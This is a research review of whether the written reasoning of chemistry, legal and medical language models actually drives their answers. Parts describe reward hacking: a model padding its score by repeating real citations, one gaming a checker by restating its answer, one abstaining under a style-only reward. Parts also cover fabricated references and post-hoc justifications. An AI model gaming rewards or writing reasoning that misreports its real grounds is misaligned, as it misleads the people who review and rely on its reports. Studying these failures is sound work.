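The evidence for ether0 is weaker still, because Li and colleagues did not alter its drafts. Instead, they used the model's gradients to estimate how much a small change in the internal representation of each word in the trace would alter the probability of the answer. Pieces of SMILES had 1.6 times the influence of an average part of the trace, and the names of functional groups had 0.6 times. For Chem-R, the figures were 2.5 and roughly 0.7 to 0.8. This suggests that ether0 also uses its drafts, but confirming it would require changing them. If it does use them, the alien prose that put off some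 chemists may affect its answers less than the fragments of structure within it.

ChemDFM-R works differently. Only 8% of its correct traces contained a draft in SMILES. Its answers seemed to depend more on words for the molecule's framework, the positions of its parts and its name, though Li and colleagues have only indirect evidence for this, such as the gradient estimates.

A chemist reviewing a proposed drug or synthesis might trust the answer because of an invented group, even if the model did not use that group. Li and colleagues call this a plausible risk but did not test whether it leads to bad decisions. They recommend treating a trace as a report whose claims need checking.

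### Paying only for clean traces

The same checker can supply a reasoning reward. Li and colleagues continued training Chem-R on 80,000 examples with GRPO and called the result Chem-R-Faithful. The new reward was

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if the trace is clean) + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination score / 100) + 0.2 × grounded claims

The hallucination score combines errors in the trace with errors in the answer. The term for grounded claims rises from 0 to 2 as the model names more real groups, up to five. Without this term, a model could avoid errors in its traces by naming no groups.

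The reward can rank a wrong answer with clean reasoning above a right answer with one false claim. A response that gives the right molecule in the right format and correctly names five groups scores 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3. If it also names a group that isn't there, it loses the 0.4 for the answer and a little from the last two terms, which leaves about 0.82. A response whose only fault is a wrong molecule scores between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on how far off the molecule is.

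Despite this, accuracy didn't measurably fall. The rate of fabricated claims dropped from 22.6% to 4.3%, and 84% to 91% of traces were clean, depending on the kind of task. This is the clearest evidence from the two models that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more truthful when the reward depends on what the trace contains.

The improvement comes from a single training run, however, and the checker that measured it also supplied the reward. A model trained against a checker can learn to phrase false claims in words the checker doesn't recognize, and because the checker's recall is unknown, nobody can tell how often that happened. Li and colleagues don't report having chemists read the new traces, which would be the obvious way to find out.

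The training also made the model more likely to write its complete answer in the trace. Chem-R did so in 14% of responses and Chem-R-Faithful in 22%. Li and colleagues suggest that this could be a shortcut. The checker accepts any group that is in the model's own answer, so a model that settles on a molecule early can get a clean trace by describing it, even if the molecule is wrong. Med-RLVR, the early medical model, also came to state its answer before explaining it, though its training did not reward the content of its reasoning.

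The perturbation tests on the retrained model are consistent with this. Wrong drafts turned 31.9% of its right answers wrong, up from 11.4% before retraining, while wrong group names did so for 1.8%, down from 5.7%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two models were tested on different sets of responses, but they suggest that the model's statements about functional groups became much more accurate while its answers depended on them even less.

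## Lawyers assess how models argue towards a judgment

A court that reaches the right result still has to give its reasons. The losing party needs them to decide whether to appeal, and later courts may rely on them. Legal scholars call this requirement reasoned elaboration. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as defensible, well-justified logic in addition to a correct outcome. Language models can give the right result without meeting this requirement. *Know Your Limits*, a 2026 study of real contracts, found that the most accurate method did not reason faithfully, because models often relied on assumptions that were not in the input.

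Legal reasons are also hard to check with software. A program can look for an acid group in a molecule, but Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues point out in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that what is true in law depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the rank of the authorities.

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) checked models' reasoning against court judgments, in which the judge sets out the parties' arguments and decides each one. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts, 300 of them reserved for testing. They left out cases in which the judge has discretion, such as claims for pain and suffering, because more than one order could be right.

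### An insurance claim as a tree of issues

In one LEGIT case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer for payment after a death. The insurer had to pay if the death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Choking would count as an external cause, but an existing medical condition would not. A paramedic's report pointed to choking. However, the deceased had previously fainted several times after drinking, which suggested an existing condition. The court dismissed the claim.

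Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each judgment into a tree of issues, and corrected the 300 test cases by hand. The root of this tree is the claim for payment, together with the court's order. Below it is the question of whether the policy covers the death, and below that are the conditions for an insured accident. A model receives the facts and the claim, but not the tree, and has to predict the order. Its response can earn up to 10 points:

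- 5 points if the final order is right
- 2/*N* points for each issue it covers
- a further 3/*N* points for each covered issue that it decides as the court did

Here *N* is the number of issues below the root. Suppose the insurance case has four: whether the policy covers the death, whether the accident was sudden, whether it was fortuitous, and whether it was external. Suppose also that the court found it sudden and fortuitous but not external.

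| Response | Order | Issues covered | Issues correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the claim, after deciding all four issues as the court did | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Dismiss the claim, saying only that the policy doesn't cover the death | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| Order payment, after considering all four issues but blaming choking | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

An answer-only reward would give the first two responses the same score, although the first would be much more useful to a lawyer. The third makes the same mistake as OpenAI's o3, which accepted the paramedic's report and named choking as the cause. Lee and colleagues call this a deduction error. EXAONE 3.5, a small model from the Korean company LG, made what they call a decomposition error. It never listed the three conditions, and its analysis became irrelevant.

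The scores can also differ between two responses that reach the same wrong order. In another case, a company had settled its debt to one creditor at the expense of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a larger EXAONE model both got the order wrong, but Gemini identified all three legal conditions for cancelling the settlement, while EXAONE identified only one.

A high score means that a model agreed with one court, which is narrower than reasoning well. A sound argument that the court never considered earns no points, and a false statement lowers the score only if it changes a conclusion. If the first response in the table had cited an invented precedent, it would still have scored 10. Lee and colleagues left citations out of the scoring because many precedents can support the same point. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers attached to one rule about debtors. The score therefore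 measures whether the reasoning supports the order more than whether each statement is true, and it doesn't test causal faithfulness.

The task may also be easier than predicting a real judgment. Gemini extracted the facts from the whole judgment, including the court's explanation of its decision, so the facts may already lean towards the court's view.

### Seven lawyers test the rubric

Lee and colleagues hired seven licensed Korean lawyers to test whether people could apply the rubric consistently. The lawyers worked in two groups that could not communicate with each other. Both groups assessed the same responses to 44 problems, which contained 300 issues in all. The researchers had picked one response to each problem at random from those of 12 general models. They asked the lawyers to mark whether the response covered each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion, but not to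 judge the overall quality of the reasoning.

The two groups' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87, above the 0.67 that Lee and colleagues give as the usual minimum. The lawyers needed only 12.78 hours in total, about 77 seconds per issue for each group, which also suggests that the rubric is easy to apply. But agreement on individual issues may have been lower, because the 0.87 refers to total scores, half of which depends on the final order.

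The researchers then had ten language models do the same job. The GPT and Gemini models agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, compared with 0.20 for Google's small Gemma-3-4B. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the LLM judge for most of the later experiments, was more lenient than the lawyers. It often gave credit for issues and conclusions that they rejected, but rarely rejected ones they accepted. According to Lee and colleagues, it treated similar legal concepts as identical.

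The judge was lenient even though its prompt required very strict treatment of legal terms, such as the difference between ownership and possession. The lawyers, by contrast, were instructed to be generous about whether a response had covered an issue. The judge's scores are therefore probably too high, yet the best of the 12 models, GPT-4.1, averaged only 5.71 out of 10.

### Training on the rubric

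Lee and colleagues next used the rubric as a reasoning reward. They trained Gemma-3-4B by GRPO, with eight responses to each problem. A larger Gemma model scored the responses during training. For comparison, they trained another copy with an answer-only reward of 10 for the right order and 0 otherwise. In both runs, a response lost 5 points for faults such as repeating itself or switching languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the models on the 300 test cases.

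| Model | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B before training | 4.02 |
| After training with the answer-only reward | 4.31 |
| After training with the rubric reward | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, a larger model without this training | 4.82 |

Training with the rubric reward made the model perform nearly as well as one almost seven times as large. It got more final orders right and decided more issues correctly than before training, but it covered fewer issues.

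Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to how errors spread through the tree. The rubric never directly rewards a model for leaving an issue out, but in their data, a wrong decision on a lower issue did more harm to the decision above it than leaving the lower issue out, so the model probably learned to avoid subtle issues. The scoring makes this plausible. In a case with seven issues below the root, covering one and deciding it wrongly earns 2/7, or about 0.29 points, while the right order earns 5. Ignoring effects on the other issues, covering that issue lowers the model's expected score if it reduces the chance of the right order by more than about 6 percentage points.

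A lawyer might prefer the opposite trade-off, because someone preparing a case can disagree with a model's view of a defence but may never notice a defence that the model left out.

Supplying legal sources did not have this drawback. When the researchers added ten retrieved citations to the prompt instead of training the model, its score rose by about 0.4, and both coverage and correctness improved. This worked even though the simpler of their two search methods found only about 4% of the citations the courts had used.

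It is more puzzling that the answer-only model got fewer final orders right than the model trained on the rubric, since its reward measured only the final order. Lee and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better outcomes. The rubric may also have helped by giving the model more to learn from. On a case where the model finds the right order 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong about two times in three. An answer-only reward then scores them all the same, but the rubric still gives a higher score to the response that decided more issues correctly.

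The experiment doesn't show whether answer-only training improved the reasoning. Each correct order is worth 5 points, so an increase of about 6 percentage points in correct orders could explain the entire 0.29-point gain. Lee and colleagues report this model's total score but no separate scores for the issues. They also ran each training method only once, and with 300 test cases a gain that small could be due to chance.

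The lawyers validated the rubric on other models' traces, but no lawyer assessed either trained model. An LLM judge produced every score in the table. Using one judge for training and another for testing reduces the risk that a model scores well only because it learned one judge's preferences. It protects less against a weakness that both judges share, such as accepting a similar legal concept in place of the right one.

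### Rewards for sounding like a lawyer

LEGIT's rubric at least compares the reasoning with a court's. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried a reward that measured only how legal a response looks. They trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO to answer yes-or-no legal questions, with the model's separate thinking mode turned off. The reward was

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

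Each quantity is the difference between the response and the untrained model's average, measured in standard deviations and capped at 3. The formula does not depend on the answer. The model was tested on 320 questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer in the required format | 0.900 | 0.109 |
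| Accuracy among those responses | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model mostly stopped answering. Sahoo and Shenk call this the "Saul Goodman effect", after a television lawyer, and argue that abstaining is the best response to a reward that does not penalize it.

Truncation may be a simpler explanation for much of the failure. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but the researchers cut every response off at 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many probably ran out of room before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish truncation from a learned habit of not committing, and that a test with a higher limit would settle the question.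 The reward caused the failure in either case, but only a learned habit would persist under a higher limit.

Only about 35 answers remained, so their higher accuracy is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. No lawyer read the responses. The researchers extracted 12 case names from a smaller test set, and five of them were "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed an automatic plausibility check, which for case names required only that each party's name have at least three letters.

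Requiring citations to be real prevents some of this, but a model can exploit that rule too. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Chinese cases and then trained it with GRPO. They kept the rewards for legal task performance and added one for the share of citations in the trace that matched a real statute's name, number and wording. That share rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

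The model had learned to cite the same statutes repeatedly. Citations per response rose from 3.18 to 12.46, and mentions of each correct and relevant statute rose from 1.21 to 4.87 on average. If a trace cites two real statutes and one invented one, 67% of its citations are real. Citing each real statute five times raises that share to 91%, though the invented one is still there. When Hu and colleagues turned this reward off once it stopped helping, citations settled at 4.27 per response and the statute score reached 0.681.

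Three legally trained readers compared 500 pairs of traces, including traces from the final version of this model, without knowing which model had written which. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.615. Hu and colleagues used these ratings to validate an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which matched the majority view 84% of the time, but they don't report which model the readers preferred. The judge rated the trained model's traces as more factually correct than DeepSeek-R1's in 64% of comparisons. However, Gemini 3 Pro had also supplied two of the rewards during training, for formal style and for whether the cited statutes supported the conclusion, so the model may have learned to write traces that Gemini 3 Pro rates highly.

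### Invented references on the Japanese bar exam

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three general models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, using three kinds of prompt, which produced 189 answers. A law graduate checked every law and precedent that the answers mentioned. The graduate counted a reference as a hallucination if its name or number matched no actual law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the original. Seven members of a law faculty, one per subject, graded the answers out of 100.

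| Model and prompt | References | Invented or false | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, question only | 681 | 34.7% | 29.8 |
| o3, with sample answers | 574 | 30.8% | 29.4 |
| o3, with sample answers and relevant statutes | 552 | 22.8% | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o, question only | 103 | 11.7% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, question only | 144 | 14.6% | 22.3 |

Given only the question, o3 made about 32 references per answer, of which 11 were invented or false. GPT-4o made about five, of which fewer than one on average was false. The law faculty still gave o3 the higher grade. Similarly, the physicians reviewing chest X-rays preferred DeepMedix-R1's traces, even though these contained as large a share of false steps as the traces they were compared with. The law graders assessed how well each answer identified and analysed the issues, and only some of their comments mentioned invented sources.

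Across all three models, 66.9% of the references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of those to statutes. Adding the relevant statutes to o3's prompt reduced its false references but raised its grade by only about one point. As in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, legal analysis did not improve as much as citation accuracy. The graders often complained about how the models applied the law to the facts, even when the prompt supplied the statutes.

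These results can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because o3 differs from the other two models in many ways. The review covered o3's written answers, not its hidden reasoning trace, and only one person checked the references.

The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The o3 version dates from April 2025 and the other two from 2024. Hu and colleagues tested newer models on choosing the right statutes for Chinese cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1 scored 0.422, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.540, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.644 and their own 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.689. Missing and irrelevant statutes lower these scores, as invented ones do, so the scores don't measure how often the newer models make references up.

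### A shovel in another defendant's hands

An answer with real citations and sound arguments may still depend on something the lawyer reading it can't see. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences by hiding parts of a case and measuring how a model's confidence in its judgment changed.

One case has two defendants. Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. Two legal models, SaulLM and BAI-Law, judged Andy correctly, with verdicts of assault and intentional injury. Legal experts chose ten phrases from the case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers sorted them into three kinds:

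- relevant to Andy's guilt, such as "bit" and "slightly injured"
- irrelevant, such as "morning"
- forbidden, because they describe what Bob did, such as "with a shovel" and "death"

Hiding every possible combination of ten phrases gives 1,024 versions of the case. From the model's confidence in each version, Chen and colleagues calculated the effect of each phrase and of phrases in combination. For example, suppose "bit" alone raises confidence by 0.3, "with an axe" alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.9. The combination then has an effect of its own of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. An effect of this kind counts as reliable if it involves at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. A second kind of effect, which appears when any one of several phrases is present, is divided equally among those phrases. The main measure is

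reliable share = total size of the reliable effects / total size of all effects

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the shares for this case as 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. Chen and colleagues audited 100 cases from each of several English and Chinese collections and concluded that more than half of the effects were unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment.

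The measure adds up the sizes of effects whether they raise or lower confidence, so effects that cancel out still count. The result therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the correct judgments depended on the wrong facts. For SaulLM, "with a shovel" raised confidence that Andy had committed assault by 0.93 and "injuring" by 0.19, while "death" lowered it by 1.04. Together, these three phrases about Bob raised it by only 0.08.

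Chen and colleagues also rely on a theorem that their effects exactly reproduce the model's confidence in all 1,024 versions. But the method has at least as many adjustable effects as versions, so it would fit any set of numbers exactly. The fit is therefore no evidence that the model works by combining phrases in this way. Their finding that a few effects account for most of the confidence is more informative.

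A robbery case from the earlier version provides simpler and stronger evidence. Two men robbed Andy, a judge, and SaulLM returned a verdict of robbery. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers made Andy a lawyer or a policeman, but changed to "Not mentioned" when they made him a volunteer or a programmer. Andy's job has no bearing on whether he was robbed, so the correct verdict depended partly on an irrelevant fact.

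These findings don't compare training methods. SaulLM and BAI-Law are legal models without a separate stage of written reasoning, and the only model in the audit with a clear link to reasoning training was a general one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The audit also measures how the case affects the verdict, not how a written trace does. Still, if an explanation from SaulLM had mentioned only the knife and the stolen belongings, a lawyer reading it would not have learned that the victim's occupation also affected the verdict.

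## Testing whether HuatuoGPT-o1's written reasoning affects its diagnosis

Researchers learned what SaulLM's verdicts depended on by editing cases, but that model wrote no reasoning to compare with their findings. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on 14 models answering medical questions, including HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They edited the question in some tests and the reasoning trace in others. They conclude that the traces are largely "decorative", meaning they don't cause the final answer.

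### How HuatuoGPT-o1 learned to reason

The audit calls HuatuoGPT-o1 "reasoning-distilled", which describes only half of its training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started from Llama 3.1, rewrote about 40,000 medical exam questions to remove the answer options, and then trained the model in two stages.

1. GPT-4o attempted a question, and a separate GPT-4o verifier compared its answer with the key. After a wrong answer, GPT-4o received a random instruction to backtrack, try a new path, check its work or correct it. Once it was right, it merged its attempts into one flowing trace, with words such as "hmm" and "wait". The researchers fine-tuned the model on 20,000 of these traces.
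2. They ran reinforcement learning on the other 20,000 questions, using proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind Med-RLVR. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0.1, and a response that skipped the reasoning 0. The verifier saw only the final answer.

The second stage therefore used an answer-only reward. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedQA from 69.0% to 72.6%.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version to answer without writing out its reasoning. After the same reinforcement learning, it scored 66.4%, about six points lower than the version that writes its reasoning. This suggests that the written reasoning helps, although training on long traces may also have taught the model some medicine that it could use without writing anything down.

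### What the audit changed and measured

Xu and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four medical collections and wrote 30 kinds of automatic edit. Thirteen altered the question, after which the model wrote a new trace and answer. These edits could change the patient's age or sex, turn "reports fever" into "does not report fever", swap "acute" and "chronic", delete a sentence or add an irrelevant one. The other 17 altered only the trace. The researchers removed the final answer, cut the trace short, deleted or reordered steps, changed a number or reworded a phrase, and had the model continue from there.

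They call an edit destructive if it changes evidence or reasoning that a faithful model should react to, and preserving if it doesn't. Their main measures are

- decoupling rate = share of edits to age, sex, negation or severity after which the new trace doesn't register the change and the answer stays the same
- faithfulness score = 0.5 × share of answers changed by destructive edits + 0.5 × (1 − share changed by preserving edits)
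- early commitment = share of questions on which the answer survives at least one of three cuts, which keep 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace

Two board-certified clinicians from an anaesthesiology department in Hefei, China, reviewed 197 of the edited questions, but not the traces. For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician thought the edit had clearly changed the correct answer. That figure includes ambiguous cases, and one clinician called 38% of the questions ambiguous. They also disagreed about whether the edited questions still made medical sense, with one rejecting 6% as invalid and the other 27%.

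The clinicians then judged 75 answers that had changed after an edit. One considered 17% of the changes harmful and the other 33%, with ten changes considered harmful by both. In one of those ten, the model reclassified a patient with apparent sepsis as non-urgent. The 75 answers came from 13 models, so these percentages aren't a rate of harm for HuatuoGPT-o1.

### HuatuoGPT-o1's results

Med42 is a medical model without special training in reasoning, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 is a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's outputs. All the models in the table have 8 billion parameters.

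| | HuatuoGPT-o1 | Med42 | Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Answers changed by destructive edits | 10% | 12% | 9% | 17% |
| Early commitment | 93% | 85% | 93% | 87% |
| Decoupling rate, by matching words | 79.5% | 68.1% | 50.9% | 71.9% |
| Decoupling rate, by LLM judge | 70.9% | 66.8% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
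| Change in accuracy after trace edits | +1.2 points | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.7 |

HuatuoGPT-o1's average accuracy of 55% in the audit is oddly low. Chen and colleagues report scores of 72.6%, 60.4% and 79.2% on three of the four collections. With those scores, the model would average 55% only if it scored about 8% on the fourth, far below guessing. The audit evidently ran the model under unsuitable conditions, which may also have made its traces worse.

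The faithfulness score of 0.53 falls within the range that Xu and colleagues treat as chance, 0.45 to 0.55. The score's formula implies that destructive edits changed 10% of the model's answers and preserving edits about 4%, so the model mostly kept its answer after either kind of edit rather than behaving randomly.

A score of 0.5 also isn't bad on these questions. A perfect doctor would change an answer only when the correct answer changes. If that happens after 1.5% of destructive edits and no preserving ones, the doctor scores 0.5 × 0.015 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.51. Xu and colleagues recognize that a changed answer isn't clear evidence of faithfulness here, so they rely mainly on the decoupling rate.

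On that measure, where a higher figure is worse, the two grading methods rank HuatuoGPT-o1 and Llama 3.1, the model it was built from, differently. HuatuoGPT-o1 does worse than Llama 3.1 under word matching (79.5% against 71.9%) but better under the LLM judge (70.9% against 77.7%). The judge agreed more closely with a human reader's labels (0.75 against 0.41 for word matching, corrected for chance). It gave HuatuoGPT-o1 credit for taking account of a change even when the trace worded it differently. The audit describes the word-matching figures as conservative, but for this model they overstated the problem. By the judge's count, HuatuoGPT-o1 and Med42 are only four points apart.

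### An unchanged answer about mountain sickness

The audit gives one worked example, from Llama 3.1. Asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the model reasoned that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's new reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer was still acetazolamide.

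This counts as decoupling, and the trace is faulty because it describes a condition that the question no longer mentions. But the answer follows from the trace. A model would produce exactly this result if it misread the question, reasoned about the acute illness and took its answer entirely from that reasoning. The decoupling rate measures whether the trace and the answer respond to the question, so it can be high even when the trace determines the answer.

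It also counts some sensible behaviour as a failure. The negation edits could be applied to only about 10% of questions and the severity edits to 14%, so roughly 60% of the edits behind each rate probably changed the patient's age or sex. In many cases neither matters, so a good trace needn't mention them.

Cases in which the answer changed but the trace didn't mention the edit look more suspicious. By word matching, these made up 16% of HuatuoGPT-o1's results and 36% of the distilled R1's. Some of them may be noise, since adding an irrelevant sentence changed Med42's answer 26% of the time, more often than changing the patient's age or sex did (20%).

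### An altered trace that the model repaired

The edits to the trace come closer to testing whether it affects the answer. They barely changed HuatuoGPT-o1's accuracy, which rose from 55% to 56%. But the edits were mild. Apart from occasionally changing a number, they didn't replace clinical claims with false ones, the way Li and colleagues did with functional groups in chemistry. The model could also see the original question and write the missing steps again before answering. The test behind the 93% early commitment figure was also mild, because a model can count as committing early if it keeps its answer with three quarters of its trace intact.

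A model can also read a false step and reject it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted errors into the traces of nine reasoning models, including the distilled R1 in the audit. One problem asks for a two-digit number *N* such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times *N*. The solution is

500 + *N* = 9*N* − 12, so *N* = 64

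The researchers inserted a false rule early in a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning trace, stating that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than that number with a 5 written in front. Following the rule would give 9*N* = 490 + *N*, or *N* = 61.25, which isn't a whole number. The model then wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the condition from the problem and went back to the correct equation.

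The model had used the trace closely enough to find the error, although the trace would have seemed irrelevant to someone who looked only at the final answer. Models often recovered this way across mathematics, science and logic problems, and they expressed doubt much more often just after an edit. Von Recum and colleagues had chosen problems that every model could already solve, which makes recovery easier. The audit doesn't report whether HuatuoGPT-o1 repaired its traces in this way.

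The audit's remaining test compared answers with and without written reasoning, but only for the nine models without reasoning training. The median difference was close to zero. Llama 3.1, however, was 12 points less accurate when it reasoned first, so its reasoning did affect some of its answers.

### Right answers that seem less faithful

A month later, a smaller study reported that correct answers tend to have less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions from MedQA and asked each model to list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They used three measures:

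- causal faithfulness = share of listed concepts whose removal from the question changes the answer
- explanation stability = average similarity of the reasoning over ten runs of the same question
- perturbation stability = share of three rewordings of the question that leave the answer unchanged

On average, removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time: 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones. All six models changed incorrect answers more often than correct ones, though for OpenBioLLM the difference could be chance. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach the right answer through a shortcut and then justify it with plausible medical language.

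Their worked example points to a simpler explanation. In it, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome deletion disorder, and correctly chose low parathyroid hormone as the expected finding. It listed five concepts.

| Concept removed from the question | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Facial abnormalities | Unchanged | Unused |
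| Heart defect | Changed | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five changed the answer, for a score of 0.6. But DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid are the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the case as printed, so there was apparently little or nothing to remove. The answer may have changed because it was unstable. The same model also switched to another answer when the question was only reworded.

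Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they asked the unedited question again and counted how often the answer changed. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, two independent runs will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If it gives its usual answer only 70% of the time, they will differ 42% of the time. These rates are close to the study's 21% and 40%, even though nothing has been removed. Random variation may therefore explain the study's results, depending on how much randomness the removal tests allowed. The models with less consistent answers did tend to score higher for faithfulness, and wrong answers are often unstable.

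### Easy questions and redundant clues

Question difficulty is another likely cause. Bolla and colleagues classed a question as easy if most of the models answered it correctly, so comparing correct with incorrect answers largely means comparing easy questions with hard ones. The model MiniMax scored 0.035 for causal faithfulness on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. They didn't compare correct and incorrect answers to questions of similar difficulty, which would separate the two effects.

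A model may use its trace on a hard question but hardly need it on an easy one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer partway through the trace. On general knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the full-size DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Their measure of the mismatch between the internal signal and the text was 0.417 for the general knowledge questions and 0.012 for the science questions. The mountain sickness question mainly tests recall, so HuatuoGPT-o1 may not need its trace to answer it.

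These results may not carry over to a model the size of HuatuoGPT-o1. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to reproduce early prediction on a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted only 29.4% of answers correctly, barely better than always guessing the most common letter (26.7%). One of the experiment's controls failed, so this evidence is also weak.

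Redundant clues can make a concept look unused even when the model relied on it. In the newborn's case, the facial abnormalities and the heart defect both point to DiGeorge syndrome. If either is enough for the diagnosis, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both would change it. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing several concepts at once. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) has the same problem because it blanks out one reasoning step at a time on MedQA questions.

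*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that can detect when steps in a trace redundantly support an answer. It alters each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The second comparison can reveal an influence that barely shows in the first. For example, if two steps each support the answer, altering one might lower the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the other is intact, but from 0.90 to 0.30 when the other has already been altered.

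Redundancy doesn't explain every step that has little effect, however. Even with both comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the steps one 35-billion-parameter model wrote on mathematics problems had almost no effect on its answer. Medical traces could easily contain as large a share of such steps.

Human annotations also contradict the idea that correct answers have less faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed 1,303 annotated traces on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Annotators marked 14% of the traces with correct answers as unfaithful, and 45% of those with incorrect answers. A test that removed one step at a time gave its lowest scores to traces that were both correct and faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a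 missing step again. The annotators, like any readers, couldn't observe what caused an answer. But the test also ranked traces in the wrong order when the researchers used hints to establish what had influenced the answer.

### What would identify a post-hoc rationale

An unchanged answer is not enough to call a trace a post-hoc rationale. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that a common measure of unfaithfulness, how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, closely followed accuracy once they corrected for models' preference for certain answer letters.

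*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) defines post-hoc reasoning as a trace that begins after the model's answer is settled. Researchers would have to show this for the particular question, for example by having the model answer it immediately many times. Even then, the trace might serve as a check, as when a doctor guesses a diagnosis at once but abandons it if the examination doesn't fit. The trace is a rationale only if the model would have given the same answer even if the trace had contradicted it.

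The edits would therefore have to reverse every part of the clinical argument, including redundant parts, and prevent the model from restoring the original. This is difficult. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that ideas removed from a trace often return a few sentences later, and that handwritten insertions have less effect than sentences the model might have written itself. They had the model rewrite the passage repeatedly until the idea no longer returned. Researchers should also edit each part of a trace separately, since Chem-R's draft structures affected some answers that its prose didn't.

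Evidence that the reasoning is fitted to the answer would come from changing the answer without editing the reasoning, then checking whether the reasoning changes to match. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, using models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. The researchers could often read the decision from a model's internal activity before it had written a word. When they altered that activity and the decision flipped, the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

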